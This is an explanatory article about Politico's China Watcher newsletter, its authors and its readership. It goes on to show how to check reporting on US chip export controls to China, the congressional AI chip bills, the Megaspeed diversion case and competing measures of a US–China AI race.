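# Politico's China Watcher newsletter and how to use it to follow US–China technology policy

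## What China Watcher is, who has written it and who reads it

China Watcher is an email newsletter about relations between the United States and China. Politico, a Washington news organisation that covers politics and government policy, launched it in May 2020, with the journalist David Wertime as its author. Phelim Kine, a former China correspondent and human rights researcher, took it over in July 2021. Relations between the two countries involve trade, Taiwan, human rights and, increasingly, technology. The US government limits which AI chips reach China through export controls, which ban certain sales abroad or require a licence for them, and politicians often describe AI as a race between the two countries. This account draws on independent sources and Politico's descriptions of its own business, not on the newsletter issues themselves.

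### Politico's free and paid readers

Politico has always written for people who work in or near government. Until December 2025 it printed a newspaper alongside its website. The paper went to the offices of most elected officials in Washington, according to The Daily Cartoonist (*Politico's Final Print Edition*, 2025). The German media company Axel Springer owns Politico (TheWrap, *Politico Lays Off 3% of Staff, Offers Buyouts to Several Newsroom Divisions*). Politico had about 750 employees worldwide in January 2026 (Tani, *Politico announces layoffs, new product*, 2026).

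Anyone can read Politico's main site. Since 2011 the company has also sold POLITICO Pro, a subscription service for professionals that offers reporting across 22 policy areas, trackers that follow bills and regulations, transcripts and government directories. The POLITICO Pro brochure *Pro Packages* also lists newsletters that only subscribers receive. Base subscriptions cost several thousand dollars, according to the trade magazine Adweek, quoted in *Politico's strategy behind energy newsletters* (Roush, 2026).

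A Pro subscription mostly buys speed and detail. Nieman Lab's *Politico Pro, one year in* (2012) follows one evening's news through both services. Late on 7 March 2012, the Senate majority leader announced a deal on amendments to a transport bill. Pro subscribers got an email about it at 10:41 p.m. and a story with the full list of amendments sixteen minutes later. Within another hour, a reporter for the main site broke a story with wider appeal, that President Obama had been lobbying Democratic senators to reject one of the amendments. Pro's editor, Tim Grieve, told his reporters to stop writing when they reached the paragraph of background, because subscribers already knew it. Newcomers need that background, so the cheaper product may well be the better one to start with.

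Nieman Lab also reported that in 2012 about a third of Pro's subscribers worked in government, from congressional offices to federal agencies and local authorities. Roughly another third worked for trade associations, think tanks and similar bodies. Organisations rather than individuals held well over 95% of subscriptions. Digiday's *Politico now has 20,000 paid subscribers*, which is more recent but also old, reported that those subscribers brought in half the company's revenue, while Politico as a whole had 30 million monthly visitors.

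These figures describe Pro's customers, not China Watcher's readers, for whom no independent source gives a breakdown. Given Politico's audience, those readers very likely include congressional aides, lobbyists and think-tank staff, but their share is unknown. A Politico newsletter may or may not require payment. Roush reported that Politico planned to put four of its five energy newsletters for August 2026 behind the Pro paywall. None of the independent descriptions of China Watcher calls it a Pro product.

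### The partnership with the South China Morning Post

Politico's push into China coverage began two years before the newsletter. On 21 May 2018 its editor-in-chief, John Harris, told staff that Politico would share content with the South China Morning Post, an English-language daily in Hong Kong. In the memo, published in *Politico partners with South China Morning Post* (Roush, 2018), Harris wrote that readers and clients had been asking for coverage of the intersection of American and Chinese affairs. He wanted more reporting on Chinese policy for the main site and especially for Pro subscribers, and he assigned Pro's editorial director, Marty Kady, to coordinate it.

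Politico and the Post could each run the other's stories when editors on both sides thought it sensible, but neither had to. Politico gained access to the work of the Post's newsroom of 350 people, about 40 of them in mainland China, and the Post gained access to Politico's reporting on American politics. *Politico Targets Asia* (O'Dwyer's, 2018) quoted the editors' argument that important stories, on subjects such as security, trade, finance and technology, benefit from simultaneous reporting "from multiple perspectives".

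Harris's memo also called the Post the only independent English-language publication in the region. The German Marshall Fund's *Can Politico Pull Off Its New Partnership With a Chinese-Owned Paper?* disputed that claim: "Someone forgot to do their fact-checking." It described the Post as "not strictly independent" because the Alibaba Group, the Chinese internet company, owns it. It also compared Alibaba with Amazon, whose then chief executive, Jeff Bezos, owns The Washington Post.

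The correction is fair, and it matters more for technology than for most subjects. Reporters on Chinese technology have to cover Alibaba, which needs the Chinese government's goodwill to do business. Readers of a Post story about Alibaba, its rivals or its regulators therefore have good reason to look for a second source. The Amazon comparison helps a little, since readers of The Washington Post have learned to take the same care with stories about Amazon. But ownership alone does not show that Alibaba changed any story, and the agreement left Politico's editors free to turn down whatever the Post offered. The criticism applies to the 2018 partnership and does not automatically apply to China Watcher, since independent accounts of the newsletter's launch do not connect it with the Post.

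### The launch under Wertime

Harris had described the partnership as a first step. The next came in 2019, when Politico's parent company hired Wertime to launch its China service. According to Peace Corps Worldwide's *David Wertime (China) new Editorial Director for China for POLITICO*, he served as a Peace Corps volunteer in China from 2001 to 2003, reads and speaks Mandarin, and co-founded Tea Leaf Nation, a website that tracked Chinese social media. He was then senior editor for China at the magazine Foreign Policy. At Politico he held the new post of editorial director for China and wrote China Watcher.

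China Watcher started when several American outlets were investing in coverage of Chinese technology and business. Axios listed Politico among them in a July 2020 article, *Chinese tech and business coverage surges amid Hong Kong crackdown*. The Wire China, a digital magazine about the country's economic rise, had started in April, and The Information, which covers the technology business, was about to launch a newsletter in Chinese. Reporting from inside the country was getting harder. China had expelled journalists from The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal, and Hong Kong, long the base for Western coverage, had a new security law. These restrictions matter less to a newsletter about Washington's side of the relationship, because its author can do much of the work without a Chinese press visa, though with less access to Chinese officials and companies.

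### What the open rate shows

Brad Dayspring, a Politico spokesperson, told Axios that China Watcher's open rates were "well north of 50%", which put it in the top tier of Politico's newsletters for engagement. This is the only readership figure for China Watcher that Politico is known to have given to another outlet.

An open rate is the share of delivered emails that recipients open. Publishers usually measure it by placing a tiny invisible image in the message and recording an opening when a reader's mail program fetches it. You can't work out the number of readers from this rate without knowing the size of the mailing list. A rate of 55% means 1,100 openings on a list of 2,000 and 110,000 on a list of 200,000. Axios gave no subscriber count, so either figure is consistent with what Dayspring said.

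The measure can also be too low or too high. It misses readers whose mail programs block images, and it can count an email nobody looked at if the program loads images automatically. The second error became much more common in 2021, when Apple's mail app began offering a privacy setting that loads images in advance, so the 2020 figure doesn't compare well with recent ones. China Watcher was also only about two months old when the 2020 figure was recorded, and people who have just signed up for a newsletter tend to open it more often than they do later.

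The figure is decent evidence that early subscribers were keen, although it came from the company's own spokesperson and was given without the other newsletters' rates for comparison. It is not evidence of influence, because an aide who opens an issue while drafting a bill counts the same as a student who deletes it after the first line. To show that China Watcher affected policy, someone would have to trace what officials did because of a particular story.

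### From Wertime to Kine

Wertime, China Watcher's founding author, soon left to cover Chinese technology full-time. In early 2021 he became executive director of a new China site at Protocol, a technology news outlet. Talking Biz News, a trade site about business journalism, listed the site's planned subjects as the "BATH" companies (Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei), Chinese stocks, regulators and "the Chinese advantage in artificial intelligence". The last phrase presupposes a Chinese lead that a reporter ought to establish first. Protocol's president, Tammy Wincup, called the site the largest investment by a Western newsroom in coverage of Chinese technology, though at launch it had two reporters and a research director besides Wertime.

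Ahmed (2021) reported in *Politico taps Kine as D.C.-based China correspondent* that Kine joined Politico in July as a China correspondent based in Washington and would produce the weekly newsletter while also writing longer stories on China. There is no independent account of who wrote the newsletter in the months between his predecessor and him.

Kine already had long experience of the region when he took the job. According to *Phelim Kine*, a biography from the Global Taiwan Institute, a research organisation in Washington, he began his career at an English-language daily in Taiwan and later spent three years in Beijing covering the financial sector for Dow Jones Newswires. He then worked for more than eleven years at Human Rights Watch, which investigates abuses and campaigns against them, including five years in Hong Kong as a China researcher. He later became deputy director of its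 Asia division.

Kine's financial reporting from Beijing is good preparation for stories about Chinese companies and the officials who regulate them, and his human rights work is a reason to expect that he knows that subject and the people in it. No independent source documents a slant in the newsletter, and his career is not evidence of one in any given issue, though readers may fairly wonder whether an advocate's habits carry over into journalism. His specialisms may matter more. The Lowy Institute's *Phelim Kine*, a profile from his years at Human Rights Watch, lists military impunity, corruption, religious intolerance and illegal land seizures among the subjects he had written about, but not semiconductors or AI. Many correspondents learn a technical beat, but when a story depends on what a chip can do or what a licence permits, the technical and legal documents are better sources.

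### China Direct, the European counterpart

Politico's European edition started its own China newsletter in the same period. In January 2021 it hired Stuart Lau, the South China Morning Post's Europe correspondent, to cover EU–China relations. Roush (2021) reported in *Politico hires Lau to cover EU-China trade* that he would help launch a weekly called China Direct in March. Lau joined the trade desk and would work with colleagues on technology and climate in several European capitals and Washington.

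China Watcher covered Washington's dealings with Beijing, while China Direct covered Europe's. That division is awkward for following technology, because American chip policy depends partly on what European companies and governments agree to. Lau's job later widened. In September 2024, *Stuart Lau*, a biography from the Estonian defence research centre ICDS, described him as Politico Europe's correspondent for both NATO and EU–China relations. Independent sources do not record what became of China Direct or how it later related to China Watcher.

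### Whether it still appears

No independent source confirms whether China Watcher was still coming out in late 2026, or who was writing it if it was. The Global Taiwan Institute's undated biography of Kine calls him the host of the weekly newsletter. The most recent firm evidence about him is from May 2026, when he was among the speakers at a Politico briefing on President Trump's visit to Beijing. POLITICO Pro's announcement, *What to Expect from the Upcoming Trump-Xi Summit* (2026), gave his title as "China & Indo-Pacific Affairs Correspondent" and did not mention China Watcher. It listed the trade truce, American farm goods and Boeing aircraft, Taiwan, and the war in the Middle East as topics, but not chips or AI, which gives an idea of how much else competes for a China correspondent's attention.

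A newsletter can close even if its correspondent keeps their job, and Politico has been closing and rearranging its products. Three days before that briefing, Roush (2026), in *Politico ends weekly labor newsletter*, reported the end of Weekly Shift, whose author said its coverage would move to Pro and the homepage. China Watcher may also have closed or changed, or it may have continued as before. A new subscriber can quickly check by first looking at the date and byline of the newest issue on Politico's site.

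## How to check a story about chip export controls and Congress

Stories about chips and China often report that Washington has "banned" or "approved" a sale. Either word can refer to a president's announcement, a letter to one company, a rule for every exporter or a bill that has passed one committee. Four checks clear up most of the confusion, in China Watcher or anywhere else:

1. Find the rule or letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office behind most chip controls, publishes its rules in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It can also write privately to a company, in which case the best evidence is often what the company tells its investors.
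2. Separate an announcement from a rule in force. Look for the date the rule took effect, then for licences, then for actual sales.
3. Identify who can change it. BIS can rewrite its own rules. Congress can override BIS with a law, which the president can veto. A committee chairman can hold hearings and send letters but can't grant or cancel a licence.
4. See what each speaker wants. Chipmakers earn money from sales to China, AI developers compete with Chinese companies, and members of Congress may want to embarrass an administration as well as change its policy.

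### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The current controls began in October 2022, when BIS restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded by designing chips just below the limits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China by cutting the speed at which chips exchange data from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In 2023 BIS tightened the rules to cover such chips by measuring total processing performance and performance density, and Nvidia brought out the H20. A chip that "complies with export controls" may therefore still be very useful.

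| Date | What happened | What kind of act it was |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Rule |
| 2023 | BIS extends the limits to the A800 and H800 | Rule |
| April 2025 | The government requires a licence for H20 sales to China | Requirement on a company |
| July 2025 | The administration says it will allow H20 sales | Announcement |
| August 2025 | BIS approves H20 sales, with 15% of proceeds going to the government | Licensing decision and revenue deal |
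| December 2025 | The administration says it will allow H200 sales for a 25% share | Announcement |
| January 2026 | BIS replaces presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 | Final rule |
| January 2026 | The House Foreign Affairs Committee approves the AI Overwatch Act | Committee vote |
| May 2026 | The government grants H200 licences | Licensing decision |
| December 2026 | Congressional leaders agree to put three chip bills in the defence bill | Agreement, not yet law |

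Even careful sources describe the April 2025 step differently. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, an article for the law and security site Lawfare, calls it a ban. The Congressional Research Service calls it a requirement to apply for a licence. The two can have the same effect, since BIS can refuse every application, but the second description is more useful. It makes clear that officials could reopen the trade by granting licences, without writing a new rule or asking Congress, and they did so within months.

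The 15% share raised a separate legal problem because the US Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, and a statute bars BIS from charging fees for export licences. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might examine whether the government had any authority to take the money. A reporter who calls the payment a "tax", a "fee" or a "share" is taking a position on a legal question, perhaps without meaning to.

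### The H200, from announcement to sales

In December 2025 the administration went further and said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is far more powerful than the H20, and that AMD could sell a comparable chip, the MI325X. But the rules had not changed yet. BIS still applied a presumption of denial, meaning it normally refused license applications. "Trump allows H200 sales" was therefore a fair report of his intention, but it didn't mean that Nvidia could start shipping the chip.

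In January 2026, the rule moved both chips to case-by-case review, in which officials judge each application on its merits. Sellers still needed licences and had to meet conditions that Khawam sets out. The chips had to stay within technical thresholds. Exporters had to certify, among other things, that their Chinese customers ran robust checks on their own users to keep the chips from the Chinese military. Shipments of each chip to China could not exceed 50% of that chip's US sales.

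According to Khawam, the cap would still let China buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, about twice what Chinese factories were likely to produce in 2026. The certificates are also hard to enforce. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out that a buyer can redirect chips once they are inside China, where American officials have little chance of checking. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the terms and told Congress that Nvidia "must live with" them.

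The 25% share also changed form, and Khawam describes it as a tariff on chips bound for China. Tariffs apply to imports, and Nvidia's manufacturing partner is in Taiwan, so the government can tax the chips when they enter the United States on their way to China. This looks like an attempt to avoid the ban on export taxes, and critics have questioned whether the tariff is legal, too.

A rule allowing exports also only lets companies apply for licences, so its announcement doesn't show how many chips will be sold. In Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), Nvidia said that licences the US government granted in May had attracted little interest. The company also reported that H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of its data centre revenue in the second quarter. Much of the reason was that Beijing told its technology companies to pause their orders after the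 December announcement, then gave some of them conditional approval while reportedly requiring them to buy Chinese chips too. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), published on the technology site Paktechstan, reported that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by December 2026.

### What the AI Overwatch Act would do

Congress's main response was the AI Overwatch Act, introduced by Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. His committee approved it on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting "present", which counts neither for nor against. Stories that give only "42 to 2" are correct but omit the "present" vote. This vote is easy to confuse with the committee's 42–0 vote in March on a different bill, the Chip Security Act. Both were committee votes, not votes of the full House.

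The central procedure in the January text came from the law on major arms sales. Before BIS could license a shipment of H200s to a Chinese company, the Commerce Department would have to notify the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee, then wait 30 days, or 60 during the summer recess. In that time Congress could block the licence by passing a joint resolution. If it did nothing, the department could go ahead.

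The president can veto a resolution to block a licence, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto. Members have introduced about 300 such resolutions under the arms sales law, and by Khawam's account none has blocked a sale. Congress's influence over arms sales comes mostly from an informal stage before the formal review period, when committee staff see the proposal and a senior member can place a hold on it. The State Department respects these holds by custom. The Commerce Department might not, in which case the 30-day period would mainly bring publicity and make each licence politically harder to approve.

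Other parts of the January bill were stricter and would have changed far more than the review period, which got most of the publicity. The bill required BIS to refuse licences, with no waiver, for chips more powerful than the H200, such as Nvidia's leading Blackwell models. The same rule covered any chip first sold after 1 January 2026 that reached the H200 tier's processing thresholds, so that Nvidia could not repeat what it had done with the H20. The bill also cancelled existing licences for the covered chips.

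The campaign against the bill shows why the fourth check matters. Within two days, about a dozen conservative influencers posted similar attacks on it. Several called it a Democratic scheme, although a Republican had introduced it and most of its cosponsors were Republicans. Two of the posts had the same typo, a lowercase L in place of the I in "AI". The publication Model Republic documented the pattern and linked several of the accounts to a public relations firm, but did not identify who had paid. Mast blamed Nvidia, which stood to lose billions and whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed the bill. The typo is good evidence of copying but not of involvement by Nvidia, which has not confirmed any role.

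Supporters of export controls have interests too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said selling chips to China was like "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". His company competes with Chinese developers who would use those chips. That doesn't make him wrong, but a story that mentions Nvidia's profits should also mention that competition.

### The case for tight controls

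China hawks, meaning here people who want tighter limits on technology, base their case on China's shortage of advanced chips. Matt Pottinger, a deputity national security adviser in Trump's first term, calls this shortage, and China's inability to make such chips at scale, the "central bottleneck" that stops it overtaking the United States in AI. In testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he cited Chinese scientists who said much the same, including Alibaba's top AI scientist. Their statements carry some weight because they come from the Chinese side, but a scientist whose employer wants more chips also has a reason to stress the shortage.

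John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, pressed the case in letters to Lutnick. In July 2025 he objected to resuming H20 sales to China, arguing that the chip was far better than anything China could make and would speed up Chinese AI. His committee can investigate and recommend, but other committees handle the bills, so his letters are evidence of what hawks want rather than what the government will do.

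Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations concluded from the January rule that no policy of selling AI chips to China could be permissive, enforceable and safe at once, and that the United States should prohibit all such exports. His argument depends heavily on enforcement. If American officials could reliably track where each chip went and who used it, allowing some sales would be easier to defend, though the chips would still add to China's supply.

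### The administration's reply and the self-reliance argument

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was one of three officials who signed the administration's AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan promotes exports of American chips, models and software to countries that join an American-led alliance. It also treats denying adversaries advanced compute, the processing power behind AI, as a matter of national security. The plan is coherent as a policy towards allies, but it does not explain why the administration agreed to sales of the H200 chip to China five months later.

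David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI and another signatory, did offer an explanation, arguing that Chinese AI should run on American chips because the United States would then keep some leverage over it. In his view, tight controls give the market to Huawei and Cambricon, two Chinese chipmakers, along with the income to improve their chips. When the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, accused Trump in September 2026 of handing China what it needed to win, a White House spokesman replied that the Biden administration had let critical technologies flow overseas and that Trump's controls were the "most rigorous" in modern history. The spokesman did not address the question about the H200.

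The self-reliance argument deserves more attention than it got in that exchange. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has a strong reason to buy from Huawei, and steady customers help any chipmaker. But China wanted independence well before the controls. The Congressional Research Service dates China's national chip policy to 2014. The policy aims to make China the world leader across the industry by 2030. Being allowed to buy Nvidia's chips hasn't changed that aim. Beijing told companies to avoid the H20, and Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association said in January 2026 that the purpose of importing Nvidia's chips was "to catch up better".

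Controls deprive Chinese AI developers of compute now but may strengthen Chinese chipmakers later, and the two sides disagree about which effect is larger and how soon it arrives. The hawks seem to be right about the short run. Chinese factories already can't meet demand, so extra customers would do little to raise their output. The outcome over a decade is much less certain and depends on whether China can buy or build the equipment to expand. The weak H200 sales undercut both sides a little, because they gave China few chips and the United States hardly any leverage.

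### Moolenaar's rolling technical threshold

Moolenaar proposed a compromise in 2025, again in a letter to Lutnick. His "rolling technical threshold" would let American companies sell China only chips slightly better than the best that Chinese factories could make in large numbers. As Chinese chips improved, the limit would rise. The proposal also called for capping China's total AI compute at 10% of America's.

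The first part is an answer to the self-reliance argument. Chinese companies would always be able to buy a somewhat better American chip, which would take customers from Huawei without giving China a large technological advance. The H200 would probably fail the test because Huawei's chips remain well behind Nvidia's. The idea assumes that Beijing would let its companies buy the American chips, and what happened with the H20 and H200 is reason to doubt that.

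The ceiling is harder to apply. If the United States had 1,000 units of compute and China had 70, American companies could sell China another 30. But if Chinese factories added 40 units, China would pass the ceiling without importing anything, and no American licensing decision could prevent it. Officials would also need a good estimate of how much compute China had, including smuggled chips, and need to decide whether to count chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

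Moolenaar's 10% limit is a share of all American AI compute, while the 50% in the January rule is a share of one chip's US sales, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. A shipment could comply with the rule and still exceed his limit.

### The defence bill in December 2026

In July 2026 the Indiana news outlet WBIW reported, in *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), that Senator Jim Banks had got the act into the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Two other chip measures were included with it, and Beijing objected to all three that month, as Chow (2026) reported for the South China Morning Post in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The word "secures" in WBIW's headline was optimistic, because the defence bill then stalled until after the November elections and inclusion in the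 Senate's text guarantees little. For example, an earlier measure, the GAIN AI Act, passed the Senate, but negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House.

This time the bills got further. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to include them. Faisal, drawing partly on Bloomberg's reporting, gives their terms at that stage:

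- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and address Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department set rules for keeping track of advanced AI chips after export, either by following their location or by checking inventories.
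- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls.

The 18-month limit differs from the January text, so the committee's 42–2 vote is not evidence of support for the current wording. Because Faisal's account is second-hand, the published text of the defence bill is a better source for important details. As of 5 December, both chambers still had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it.

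Industry groups oppose the package. In a letter to congressional leaders, a coalition led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, argued that tracking would persuade foreign buyers that American products "cannot be trusted". This objection is plausible but hard to measure, and Nvidia weakened it by announcing on 30 November that some foreign customers would have to use Nvidia's own tracking software. The Dutch government objected to the equipment limits on ASML's behalf.

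### Megaspeed and the disputes over enforcement

Most of the pressure on Congress in these weeks came from the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. A story about "Nvidia chips in Chinese hands" may refer to any of three things: a licensed sale; diversion, as suspected in the Megaspeed case, in which a lawful sale ends with a buyer the rules exclude; or renting, in which a Chinese developer can use chips in Malaysia over the internet without any chip crossing a border.

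The Department of Justice (2026) gives the firmest chronology in a joint statement with the Commerce Department, published on 17 November. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for sales records, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person the same month. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement is a primary source for these dates, but it also praises Lutnick's "excellent work" at a time when senators were questioning it. Its count of seventeen defendants in six smuggling investigations refers to the departments' wider record, and the statement reports no charges against Megaspeed.

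What Nvidia knew matters because a company's liability for the final use of its exports depends on its knowledge, as the Congressional Research Service explains. The government can put an exporter on notice with an "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells the company that it needs a licence to ship to a particular customer. Nvidia says that it received no such letter about Megaspeed and that its block was voluntary, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, a Fortune article by Gioino (2026). The block may have been legally voluntary, but it came a month after investigators asked for the records.

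Huang told two House committees on 1 December that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang had accepted under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China. Both statements could be true, because the chips could have come through other companies. Meeks's statement therefore doesn't support a headline that Huang admitted Megaspeed had diverted chips.

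The New York Times reported, based on unnamed officials, that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Commerce investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who oversees BIS. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises that report and the department's reply that it acted "strictly by the book". No public court filing supports either account.

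The politicians asking questions want different things. At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December, Scott spoke of a race the United States had to win and asked whether companies could be trusted without constant oversight (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, blamed both the administration and Nvidia, and she also wants to rein in AI development generally. Meeks has asked why officials never passed their concerns about Megaspeed to Nvidia. Gioino observes that if officials had serious suspicions in 2024 and sent no formal warning, Huang's defence becomes easier and Lutnick's position harder.

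Scott has ordered the Commerce Department to preserve its records and asked for a list of every "is informed" letter that BIS has issued since January 2025. That list would be better evidence of what the government told Nvidia than any speech. A Senate panel has also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick, but it takes effect only if he misses a hearing planned for 17 December (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*, Axios).

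## How to judge claims that the United States or China is winning an AI race

Politicians on both sides of the chip dispute describe AI as a race that either the United States or China will win. This makes three doubtful assumptions: that there is a single goal, that two countries are pursuing it, and that someone can measure the gap between them.

In Washington, winning the AI race often means being the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three ideas that became popular among policymakers after the release of ChatGPT: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. If all three are right, a lead of a few months could decide the race, but such a lead matters much less if the benefits come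 from years of putting AI to work in factories and offices.

Some analysts think Beijing is aiming for those slower benefits. The Week's *Is China winning the AI race?* quotes Karson Elmgren of RAND, an American research organisation, who thinks the Chinese government cares more about "concrete problems like economic growth and industrial upgrading". Zhang Yaqin, a former technology executive, similarly contrasts American firms that build the most advanced models with Chinese developers who apply AI. On this view, both countries could claim to have won if the United States reached AGI first but China got more economic value from weaker models.

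It is also unclear whether the competitors are countries or companies. Companies build the leading models, and those in the United States compete with each other at least as directly as with anyone in China. A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that the only AGI race under way is among companies based mostly in the United States.

### How the lead changes with the measure

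Most estimates of the gap in AI models compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which stay on their developers' computers. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so this is a partial proxy for comparing the two countries.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each open-weight model a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general performance index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed models. The claims that China leads in open-weight AI and that the United States leads in AI were therefore both true that day.

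Even for one model on one index, the lag depends on the end date used. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October, 52 days after the matching American model came out. It released the weights on 4 November, after 64 days. Raschka's figure of 93 days counts to the date of the comparison, so it grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. The headline of EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) adds "Within 93 Days", which makes Moonshot look a month slower than it was.

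Scores can shift just as quickly. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on another index the day it came out, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. By 4 December, EconoTimes put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. The gap may have widened because newer American models came out or because the index moved to a new version, since Raschka notes that its tests change between versions.

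The choice of test matters too. The research group Epoch AI keeps a separate index for cybersecurity. In October, the best open-weight model on it was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute tested slightly older models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

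A low cybersecurity score can also be deliberate. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, programs that attack a security flaw, before releasing its weights. This change could distort later comparisons, but it doesn't explain Epoch AI's figure, which was published a week before the model came out.

Models may also score higher on published tests because the questions, or similar ones, end up in their training data. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Epoch AI compared the two countries directly and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. An average over several years is a poor guide to the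 gap today, and a writer could easily pick a dramatic figure from the range.

### Computing power

The gap looks far larger in computing power. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The estimate is based on satellite images of the cooling units, which show how much heat they can remove and therefore how much power the computers can draw, and on Huawei's chip sales, which suggest what chips are inside. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing power.

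The 7% is imprecise because the estimate for Horinger ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) also projects that another building will open around 22 December, which would raise the figure to about 9% if Colossus 2 stayed the same size.

It also compares only one site in each country, so it does not measure China's total computing power against America's. At least two other Chinese sites may match Horinger, and Epoch AI's database covers only about 44% of the world's AI compute, according to its *AI data centers*. Estimates for whole countries show a smaller gap. Parrack (2026) puts the US lead at nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, and Dan Wang puts it at about seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

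Chip production gives another ratio. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. The gap between the two countries' usable computing power is smaller, because Nvidia sells to many countries and Chinese companies also use chips from other makers.

The figures of three months, six to seven months and 7% can all be correct, because the first measures general test scores, the second hacking skills and the third the size of one site. A developer with few chips can still train a strong model by using them well and learning from others' work. The shortage would limit it more in how many experiments it could run and how many customers it could serve. Parrack argues that as AI takes over more research, extra computing power will increasingly work like extra staff.

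China also leads on some measures. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a huge expansion of China's electricity supply that could help it narrow the gap. But power is useful only with chips to run on it, and Horinger has plenty of energy but inferior chips. China files over 70% of the world's AI patents, according to The Week, but a count of filings doesn't show how many of the inventions are good.

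### How the same race supports opposite policies

Supporters and opponents of chip sales to China both promise that their policy will keep America ahead. A Council on Foreign Relations article argues for blocking sales and calculates that three million H200s sold in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. David Sacks has the same goal but argues for sales, because he thinks Chinese AI should depend on American chips.

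The Council's forecast is more useful than the slogan because a reader can check its assumptions. Three million chips is over three times what Khawam estimates the January cap would allow, and actual sales have been tiny. The article also claims that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would still leave it below half of Nvidia's output. That implies a ratio of more than 200 to one, while Somala and Bye give 25 to one. The ratios may differ because Nvidia's output is growing fast and they compare different years, so a reader would need to know those years before repeating either one.

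Parrack thinks the United States has enough of a lead that it has room to develop its most advanced AI more slowly, because its real advantage is computing power rather than a few months of research. Wang starts from similar numbers but wants Americans to settle their fears about AI and extend the lead.

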